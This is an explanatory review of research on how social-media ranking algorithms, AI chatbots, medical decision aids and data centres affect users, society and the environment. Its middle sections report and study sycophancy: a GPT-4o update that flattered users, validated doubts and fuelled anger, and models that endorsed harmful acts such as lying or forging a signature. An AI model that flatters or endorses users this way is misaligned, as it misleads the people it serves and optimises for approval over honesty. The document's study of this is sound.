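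The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the audit captured feeds at single moments. Participants reported their feelings right after reading each tweet, so the audit didn't measure whether those feelings lasted. Milli and colleagues cite experiments by Guess and others that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds and found no significant effect on users' hostility to political opponents between two weeks and three months later. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes contradictory results from large field experiments on how feeds affect polarisation more broadly.

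### Values on X

Epstein and colleagues studied a related question on X in September and October 2024, using the feeds of 715 American users they recruited. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed, from a standard list of 19 that includes tradition and caring. They then compared the values each user claimed to hold, the values in posts from accounts the user followed, and the values in posts X's algorithm promoted.

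People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with a correlation of 0.30 (on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is perfect opposition). What the algorithm selected from those accounts was slightly opposed to their values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and when the study was repeated, the Republican figure was slightly positive.

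Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People tended to like and repost things that matched their values, but they also replied to posts that annoyed them, and X's formula favours replies. If Democrats argue with posts they dislike, the algorithm may show them more of the same, which gives them more to argue with. This would be a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing.

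The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The researchers had data on 961 acts of engagement from 149 people, and only 6.8% of these, or about 65, were replies. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally. Part of the partisan gap may also have another source. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites an audit that used 120 automated accounts during the 2024 presidential election and found that right-leaning accounts gained the most from X's recommendations to people who did not follow them.

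### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's experience suggests that when a platform changes everyone's ranking, writers and publishers learn what the new formula rewards and produce more of it. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people can't detect this important effect.

In early 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by a new measure, "meaningful social interactions". The measure gave different numbers of points to likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took account of how well the people involved knew each other, according to a report on the company's internal documents by KVIA, a Texas television station. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said he wanted people to see more from friends and family and less from businesses and the media. CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021) recounts that he cited research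 suggesting that content from brands and publishers did less for users' well-being.

According to an internal research note from November 2019, the change quickly helped Facebook's engagement problem. But in memos that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained in 2021, Facebook's researchers wrote that the change was making the feed "an angrier place", and staff warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts.

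Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, complained in an email that a post which had readers arguing about race was doing well, while his company's articles on self-care and animals were doing poorly. According to the *Journal*'s article, which US Congress (2021) reprinted in a hearing record, BuzzFeed had a vested interest because it had built its business on spreading content through Facebook.

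Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that "the world's divisions" had been growing for decades and that the ranking changes were not to blame for them, according to the News Media Alliance, a publishers' trade body with its own stake in the dispute. Stone's point about history is fair, but the accusation in the memos was narrower, and a ranking change can make a feed angrier without causing a country's political divisions.

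The memos are valuable because their writers had access to data that outsiders lack. But the memos that reached the public are a selection that came through journalists, and the quoted passages give no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell from them how much angrier the posts in the feed became, or how much of the change would have happened anyway.

Facebook said it adopted the measure to improve well-being, so the anger was at first an unintended effect. After its researchers reported the problem, the company knowingly kept any parts of the formula it left in place.

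### Do recommendations lead people down rabbit holes?

The best-known accusation against feeds is that they gradually draw people into extreme material. *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat, 2023) defines a rabbit hole more broadly, as a shift from mainstream recommendations to highly personalised ones that lock the user into a narrow feed. The study sent automated viewers through more than 16 million recommendations and found some rabbit holes of this kind. However, a narrow feed need not be extreme, and one full of chess videos probably does the user little harm.

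Early researchers often blamed YouTube for leading users to extremist content. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that Ribeiro and others traced commenters over time and found that many moved from milder right-wing channels to far-right ones. In *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content*, six of seven studies implicated the recommender in pathways to extremist content.

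These findings don't settle whether commenters migrate because the algorithm leads them or because their opinions are changing for other reasons. One of the six studies found that users could get from anti-extremist videos to extremist ones within two clicks, but this doesn't show how many people do. The political scientists Munger and Phillips argued that YouTube was serving an audience that already held radical views. Ledwich and Zaitsev went further, claiming that YouTube's recommendations favoured mainstream media and so had a deradicalising influence.

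To separate a recommendation algorithm's effect from users' own choices, researchers use *sock puppets*, accounts run by software that imitates a person. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* measured the slant of videos from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right) as its sock puppets followed successive recommendations. The average slant moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the very-right ones. The drift was statistically significant but tiny, though these accounts started near the ends of the scale and had little room to move further out.

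*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) compares bots with real people. Four bots first watched the same videos as a real user, so that YouTube would treat them alike. One then continued to copy the user's choices, while the others followed simple rules, such as always playing the top recommendation. On average, the rule-following bots watched less partisan content than the user did, and the gap was widest for users who watched the most partisan content. If the algorithm had been pushing people towards the extremes, the rule-following bots should have watched more partisan content than the users did.

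This is the strongest evidence that what users watch depends mostly on their own tastes. It fits with research cited by Milli and colleagues, which found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. The evidence is limited because a user's viewing history, which the bots inherit, may already reflect years of earlier recommendations. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* also mentions evidence that YouTube began to steer some traffic away from extreme content and towards mainstream media after changes around 2019, so conflicting studies from before and after those changes may both be right.

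Even when people do get one-sided recommendations, a short exposure seems to change their opinions little. Experiments on YouTube in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* support this, although they can't rule out an effect that builds up over years.

### TikTok

YouTube viewers can search and subscribe, but TikTok's "For You" feed leaves nearly every choice to the algorithm. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 323 tests run over 27 weeks before and just after the presidential election. In most tests, a new account played up to 400 videos favouring one party on the first day, and then played whatever TikTok recommended over the next six days. The accounts received more than 280,000 recommendations in total.

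TikTok accounts with Republican viewing histories received about 11.5% more content that matched their politics than accounts with Democratic histories did. Compared with Republican accounts, Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, most of it attacks on Democrats. Public measures such as likes, views and follower counts did not explain the gap, and Ibrahim and colleagues could not tell whether it came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else. They had to classify videos by transcript, and only 23% of the distinct videos had one.

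The results offer mixed support for the idea of a rabbit hole. Recommendations became more partisan on both sides over the 27 weeks, but the researchers created new accounts every week, so this trend reflects changes on TikTok or in the election campaign. Within a single account's week, political content rose sharply after the first day of viewing and then declined, although it stayed above the level of accounts with no political history. If the feed had been drawing users ever deeper, political content would have kept rising. However, the bots watched whatever they were shown, and a person who skipped everything except politics might have seen a different pattern.

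Other studies of TikTok focus on people with a particular vulnerability, and their findings are more worrying. *Normalizing toxicity* reports a fourfold increase in misogynistic content on the "For You" page after five days of use. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* describes a study by Griffiths and others of over a million videos from the feeds of users who donated their data. People with eating disorders received disproportionate amounts of dieting, exercise and pro-eating-disorder content, whether or not they had clicked "like" on such videos.

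TikTok has ranked videos partly by how long people are likely to watch them, which is a less deliberate signal than a "like". Someone with an eating disorder may be unable to look away from a dieting video they would rather not see, and a system that treats watch time as a sign of preference will show them more. Kleinberg and colleagues' model describes this situation, though the potential harm here is much greater than lost time. This explanation remains an inference because data on what people see cannot show how a company's algorithm chose it, and such data are even further from settling the dispute over teenagers' mental health.

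TikTok gives users a "Not Interested" button, which could supply the missing signal. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) reports that some users say the button fails to stop the recommendations. It also cautions that a button can have a measurable effect and still do less than people expect.

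## What do AI assistants and decision aids do to the people who rely on them?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. A decision aid does a narrower task, such as marking suspicious spots on a medical image for a doctor to check. Either can work well and still change its users, for example by making them surer that they are right or by leaving a skill unpractised. Randomised experiments have found some short-term effects of this kind from flattering assistants. There is much less evidence for lasting effects or lost skills.

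### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update unintentionally made the model noticeably more *sycophantic* (too ready to flatter people and agree with them) and also led it to validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

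OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals, each with its own weight, measure such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

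A training signal can lose influence when another is added, even if nobody alters the first. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a frank reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. Training on the primary signal alone favors the frank reply. If user feedback makes up 40% of the total, training favors the flattering reply, 7.2 to 6.8. A thumbs-up is usually informative, but it is a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies once models are trained to earn it.

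The update also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the memory feature made the flattery worse. OpenAI said only that memory contributed in some cases, and that it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

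Several rounds of testing failed to stop the release. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions in subjects such as maths and coding, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its safety evaluations focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might do. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with those of the old one. These users seemed to like the new version.

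The A/B test could hardly have detected the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. Training had just taught the model to earn more thumbs-up ratings, so it was likely to score well whether it had become more helpful or only more agreeable.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Others worried about its tone and style, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company gave favourable numbers more weight than the testers' vague impression, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

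OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B test results are good.

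OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for the weights of the signals. The account is still unusually informative, because companies seldom explain why they overruled their own testers. It does not show how the flattery affected people, since measuring that requires an experiment with a comparison group.

### How often assistants take the user's side

Sycophancy extends beyond one bad update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They counted how often each model endorsed something a user had done or planned to do, excluding answers that neither endorsed nor rejected it. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

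In one test, Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that the writer was at fault in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions that included lying about when documents were sent and pasting a former supervisor's signature onto new work. Reddit voters can be wrong about who was at fault, but the result held up when the researchers used other people's judgements as the baseline.

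### Quarrels

Cheng and colleagues then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Some participants received replies that endorsed what they had done, and others received replies that disapproved of it. Everyone then rated on seven-point scales how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

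| Participants | What they did | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | Imagined being in a quarrel and read a warm or machine-like reply | 62% higher with flattery | 28% lower |
| 801 | Imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| 800 | Discussed a real quarrel of their own in a live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

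The live chat was closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects, about one point on the first scale and half a point on the second. Neither the warmth of the reply nor its label significantly changed these judgements, so labelling advice as AI-generated would probably not protect people. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

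These comparisons have no neutral group. If a chatbot that tells people they were wrong makes them more willing to apologise, its criticism accounts for part of the gap and flattery only for the rest. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out "neutral" replies because participants often took them as approval. That is a fair reason, but it means nobody can tell from these figures how people would have felt if they had consulted no one. The experiments also measured intentions after a single exchange, and people who intend to apologise do not always do so.

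A later project with two of the same authors did include a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 1,099 people about conflicts after one conversation. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right. But they suggest that the disapproving replies caused some of the earlier effect.

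### Decisions and beliefs

In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), AI assistants moved people away from the direction they already leaned. Of 249 researchers the two economists surveyed, 82% predicted that the assistants would push people further in that direction, as one might expect if assistants mostly tell people what they want to hear.

The experiment involved 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including how to invest, how much money to share and what the stock market would do. Each person faced ten of them. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide alone, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

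The ordinary chatbot flattered people and gave 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices with the chatbot than without one. The gap between them shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. It shrank by a statistically significant amount in 10 of the 30 tasks and grew significantly in only one. A more sycophantic chatbot weakened the effect but did not push people further apart than those who had decided alone.

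Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even flattering answers contained facts and counterarguments that people had missed. Accuracy on tasks with a right answer rose by 0.12 standard deviations, which supports this explanation. Their study is the best evidence against the view that flattery generally distorts decisions, because it compares using a typical chatbot with using none. It is less informative about quarrels, because someone choosing an investment has no past conduct to defend and may find it easier to accept a counterargument.

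Conlon and Schwardmann summarise a study by Rathje and others in which standard models had no effect on people's attitudes to four highly polarised political issues. Models with more explicit instructions to flatter or challenge people sometimes did shift their attitudes.

How informative an assistant's answers are seems to matter a great deal. Someone trying to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 might guess "even numbers". A chatbot that offers 8, 10, 12 as support has said nothing false, but these numbers also fit the rule "any rising numbers". Only an example that fits the real rule but not the guess, such as 1, 3, 7, could reveal that the guess is too narrow. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an online experiment with a rule-discovery task, in which the default behaviour of a popular chatbot had much the same effect as giving people confirming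 evidence. People became more confident but got no closer to the truth. Even a perfectly logical person could make this mistake by treating the chatbot's examples as a fair sample.

Beginners are especially vulnerable to sycophantic chatbots because they are less able to tell which of their ideas need correcting. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a highly sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one by testing novices' beliefs before and after they used a chatbot on problem-solving tasks. The less sycophantic chatbot turned more of their wrong beliefs into correct or neutral ones. Users of the more sycophantic one missed a chance to learn and had no way of noticing. Help that speeds up work can do similar harm. Conlon and Schwardmann cite research by Y. J. Chen and others in which AI improved short-run productivity but reduced longer-run gains.

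### More similar choices

The narrowing of differences that Conlon and Schwardmann measured is welcome when a question has a right answer, but harder to judge when people want different things. How much money to share with a stranger, for example, is a matter of preference. If millions of people consult the same few assistants about it, they could come to weigh more similar considerations and so make more similar choices.

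The narrowing did not differ significantly between objective and subjective tasks. In subjective tasks, participants who had used the ordinary chatbot were 0.12 standard deviations more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. This is some evidence against the idea that the chatbot had steered them away from their real preferences, although flattery could also make people more confident. The measure of narrowing compares the average choices of two groups, so it does not show whether choices within each group became more uniform.

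Even a small effect is worth watching when an assistant has many users. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to figures that Conlon and Schwardmann cite. An assistant with that many users could influence a society far more than a single friend who gives everyone the same advice.

### Do people want to be flattered?

One worry about sycophancy is that companies may have little commercial reason to reduce it if users prefer it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, trusted their source more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Many called the flattering model "objective" or "fair". Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people chat with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, unlabelled and in random order. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, mostly because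 it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

But Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants considered the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot, with no clear trend over time. The explanation may be that people like agreement but dislike obvious fawning. If so, companies would have little reason to make assistants more or less sycophantic than they are now. A training change made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

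### Loneliness and emotional reliance

Chatbots can relieve loneliness for a while. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and others, reported in Stanford Social Innovation Review, AI companions (chatbots that people use for company) reduced loneliness over a day and over a week. The relief may not be specific to chatbots. In a study of college students, messaging a chatbot daily for two weeks reduced loneliness by about 2%, no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal, according to excerpts from a 404 Media article by Thomas, *Texting a random stranger better for loneliness than talking to a chatbot*. Students who instead texted a randomly chosen fellow student became about 9% less lonely.

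*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people sent a chatbot more than 300,000 messages. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these differences had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it.

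People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. The researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so this finding does not show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, heavy use may make people lonelier, or both. Since every group had a chatbot, the trial could not establish whether people would have been better off without one.

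Ibrahim and colleagues provide the best evidence of a harmful effect over several weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral chatbot.

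That difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory, so the finding needs a repeat study. Time spent with other people did not change, and neither did intellectual humility, the willingness to admit that one might be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot changed the standard by which people judged their friends. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 points among users of the sycophantic chatbot. This narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction, although this kind of analysis cannot prove that it caused the effect.

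The chatbots in this study retained no information between conversations, but commercial assistants can retain information about their users, which might make them feel more like friends. The study also lasted only three weeks, and people may confide in an assistant for years. Experiments of this size are also too small to reliably detect rare and severe harm, such as the delusions and suicides that news reports and lawsuits have linked to chatbots.

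### Doctors without their software

A decision aid may also do part of a task so well that its users stop practising it. The most closely studied example is colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

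Detection software for colonoscopy marks suspected growths on the screen. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, described in Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, the software raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it. These doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the software was introduced, and in 145 of 648 examinations without it (22.4%) afterwards.

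The drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to the medical news site HMP Global Learning Network, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they did not assign anyone at random, and other things may have changed over the same period. For example, if doctors tended to use the software for patients who seemed more likely to have growths, the examinations without it would have had fewer growths to find. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also urged caution about blaming AI alone.

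A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found one or more polyps (growths on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across.

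| Doctors | Before | With software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the improvement among less experienced doctors while they had the software. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. Six of the 13 doctors got worse between the first phase and the last, five got better and two stayed the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

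This trial was not randomised either. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and some less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software's removal could plausibly be anywhere from 24% lower than before to 12% higher, so a modest lasting loss is still possible.

Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two studies. Budzyń and colleagues examined doctors who were still using the software for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. People may look less carefully while they often have help, then start looking carefully again after the help ends. This idea fits earlier research, which found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. Alternatively, the studies may have measured different things. In the trial of 685 patients,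 the software mainly helped doctors find small adenomas. The Norwegian measure ignores growths under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding the smallest adenomas.

Losing unaided skill matters more when the aid is often absent or wrong. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, also described by Sánchez, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened and cut the scan-reading workload by 44%. A clinic with results like these would be wrong to switch the software off just to keep its doctors in practice. Doctors gain less from a good aid when a task is open-ended. In a randomised trial using written cases, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%.

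The aid's errors are more troubling, because they can mislead a doctor who would otherwise have judged correctly. Sánchez describes smaller studies in which people reading scans became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Training may not be enough. In another trial, a model's wrong advice misled even doctors who had taken a course on how AI works and where it fails.

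## What does AI do to the environment?

Much of AI's environmental harm is an externality, because the electricity, water and machinery it uses also affect people who may never use AI, such as a data centre's neighbours. The other effects of feeds, chatbots and decision aids fall mostly on the people who use them.

Building and running AI hardware has direct environmental effects, such as carbon emissions and discarded chips. How people use AI can also help or harm the environment, since software can save fuel in a cement works or help an oil company find another field. AI also changes behaviour, because people tend to use more of something when AI makes it cheaper. Meters can record much of what the hardware consumes, but estimating the effects of applications and behaviour also requires a judgement about what would have happened without the AI, so those estimates are much less certain.

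### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit on a household bill. Spencer and Singh (2026), in the IEA report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, put the figure for 2025 at 485 TWh and expect it to roughly double by 2030.

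| | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |
| AI-focused data centres | under 155 TWh | 465 TWh |
| AI-focused share | under a third | about half |

The 2025 figure for AI is inferred from their projection that AI-focused consumption will more than triple to about 465 TWh. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published energy estimates, cites a similar share from the research firm Gartner, which expects AI servers to use 31% of data-centre electricity in 2026. Neither number measures AI's electricity use exactly, because ordinary servers also run some AI and AI-focused data centres do some other work.

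AI's share of data centres' electricity use is rising quickly. Consumption by AI-focused centres grew 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In its newest projection, from November 2026, the agency expects data centres to use 1,000 TWh by 2030, with AI-optimised facilities responsible for about 75% of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026).

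The IEA bases its model on server shipments, which is safer than adding up construction plans. In Texas, data centre developers have requested about 160 gigawatts (GW) of grid connections, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Spencer and Singh cite analysts who think the world's current production of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. At that rate, meeting the Texas requests alone would take more than six years of world output, so developers are unlikely to build all of that capacity soon.

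### How Google measured a prompt

In August 2025 Google published the most detailed account so far of the resources a chatbot uses to answer one question. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of energy in May 2025, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds.

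They built the figure in four steps:

1. List every model that serves the Gemini apps, including the supporting models that classify prompts and route them.
2. Measure the power that the machines running those models draw, including machines on standby for a surge in traffic.
3. Multiply by the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total energy to the energy its computers use. Google's average is 1.09, so cooling and other overheads add 9%.
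4. Divide each model's energy by the number of prompts it served.

| Component | Wh per median prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory beside them | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overheads | 0.02 |

A narrower method, which counts only the energy used by the AI chips and samples Google's most efficient data centres, gives 0.10 Wh for the same service. Many outside benchmarks have a similar scope.

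Google's wider boundary still leaves out training, data storage, the networks outside its data centres, and users' phones and laptops. It also covers only text prompts in one family of apps, so the result can't be applied to a generated video or to an agent that works for an hour.

The published carbon figure of 0.03 grams per prompt also depends on Google's choice of market-based accounting, which credits a company for the clean power it buys. On that basis, Google's electricity caused 94 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour in 2024, while the local grids that supplied it averaged 345 grams. Using the grid figure raises the total per prompt from about 0.033 to 0.093 grams, which is nearly three times as much but still very small.

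### Why a median can mislead about a total

To calculate Google's median energy per prompt, Elsworth and colleagues rank the models by their average energy per prompt, find the model that served the middle prompt, and report that model's average. The result is therefore not exactly the energy of the middle prompt. They avoided the mean because a small number of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy and make the mean fluctuate.

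That is a sensible way to describe a typical user, but a total is the mean times the number of prompts, and Google published no mean. Here is a made-up service that handles 100 requests a day:

| Request | Energy each | Requests in year 1 | Requests in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 0.2 Wh | 80 | 70 |
| Long reasoning problem | 5 Wh | 18 | 20 |
| Task for an agent | 150 Wh | 2 | 10 |
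| **Median request** | | **0.2 Wh** | **0.2 Wh** |
| **Daily total** | | **406 Wh** | **1,614 Wh** |

Multiplying the first year's median by 100 would give 20 Wh, a twentieth of the true total. In the second year, the total quadruples but the median stays the same.

Google says the energy used by its median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a further 1.4-fold reduction to busier machines. This doesn't show that Gemini's total energy consumption fell. Google's overall electricity use kept growing from 2023 to 2024.

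### What other researchers find

Bahi compared 134 estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them to a common boundary. The estimates for a short chat answer range from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh, a factor of about 100. The lowest is for a small open model, and the highest comes from a 2023 calculation based on early assumptions about ChatGPT. The five estimates for either the default model in ChatGPT or Gemini or a generic large service lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. One is Google's measurement, three are from bottom-up models, and the fifth is 0.34 Wh from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who gave no method. Even without Altman's figure, the agreement is good evidence that a short answer uses a few tenths of a watt-hour.

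The numbers for heavier work are larger and much less certain.

| Task | Bahi's reference value (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 |

Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from one modelling study. The agent figures come from two analysts who worked from their own usage logs. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and no company discloses how much energy that takes. One of the analysts assumed that rereading takes between 1% and 25% as much energy as reading new text, and this assumption accounts for most of the range.

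Laboratory measurements also suggest that agents use more energy, though how much more depends on the comparison. *Where Does the Energy Go* (2026) found that an agent working through its steps in sequence used 63 times as much energy per token (a word or part of a word) as a server kept fully busy with many requests. The chips sat idle while the agent waited for its tools, so better scheduling might save some of this energy. *When Is Smaller Greener* (2026) summarises work by Panigrahy and Tyagi, who divided the energy of all attempts, including failures, by the number of goals achieved. Agents needed about four times as much energy per success as a single call to a model, but they needed less when a tool replaced a long stretch of generated text.

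Energy per successful task seems the fairest measure of AI's energy use, because it includes the energy spent on failed attempts. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, also leans towards this measure and describes the energy consumption of agents as "largely unexplored".

Ordinary chat uses too little electricity to explain the industry's building plans. Spencer and Singh estimate that 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all internet searches, would use roughly 3.6 TWh a year at a generous 1 Wh each. That is less than 1% of what data centres use, so they infer that most of the planned capacity must be for something else, such as training, video, agents or business software. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each gave agents ten tasks and asked twenty short questions a day, the average load would be about 63 GW, close to that of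 all the world's data centres in 2026. This calculation is an illustration of scale and assumes that agents get no more efficient.

### When efficiency leads to more use

Suppose a service answers 100 queries at 1 Wh each, using 100 Wh in total. If its engineers halve the energy per query and the number of queries triples, the service uses 300 × 0.5 = 150 Wh, 50% more than before.

Whether the engineers' work saved energy depends on why queries tripled. If the lower cost caused all the growth, the improvement raised consumption by 50 Wh, an outcome known as the Jevons paradox. If queries would have doubled anyway, the service would have used 200 Wh without the improvement, so the engineers saved 50 Wh even though the total went up. They might have expected to save 100 Wh, half of 200, but the extra queries cancelled half of that saving, a loss called the *rebound effect*.

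The IEA estimates that energy use per AI task has recently been falling at least tenfold a year. Major providers reported that their number of active users roughly tripled over the past year. If each user had kept requesting the same number and kind of tasks, electricity consumption would have fallen by around 70%. Instead, AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. Users must therefore be requesting far more tasks or far more demanding ones, or companies must be doing much more training, or both.

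Spencer and Singh attribute part of the growth to the Jevons paradox, because efficiency makes AI cheaper and so increases its use. This is plausible, but better models would have attracted many users even at the old prices. Aggregate figures don't show how much each cause contributed, so the size of the rebound effect in AI is unknown.

### Water, air and old hardware

Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water. Google estimates that a prompt uses 0.26 millilitres, about five drops. It calculated this by multiplying the energy that the computers use by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, the average water use of its data centres. The estimate omits the water that power stations evaporate to generate the electricity.

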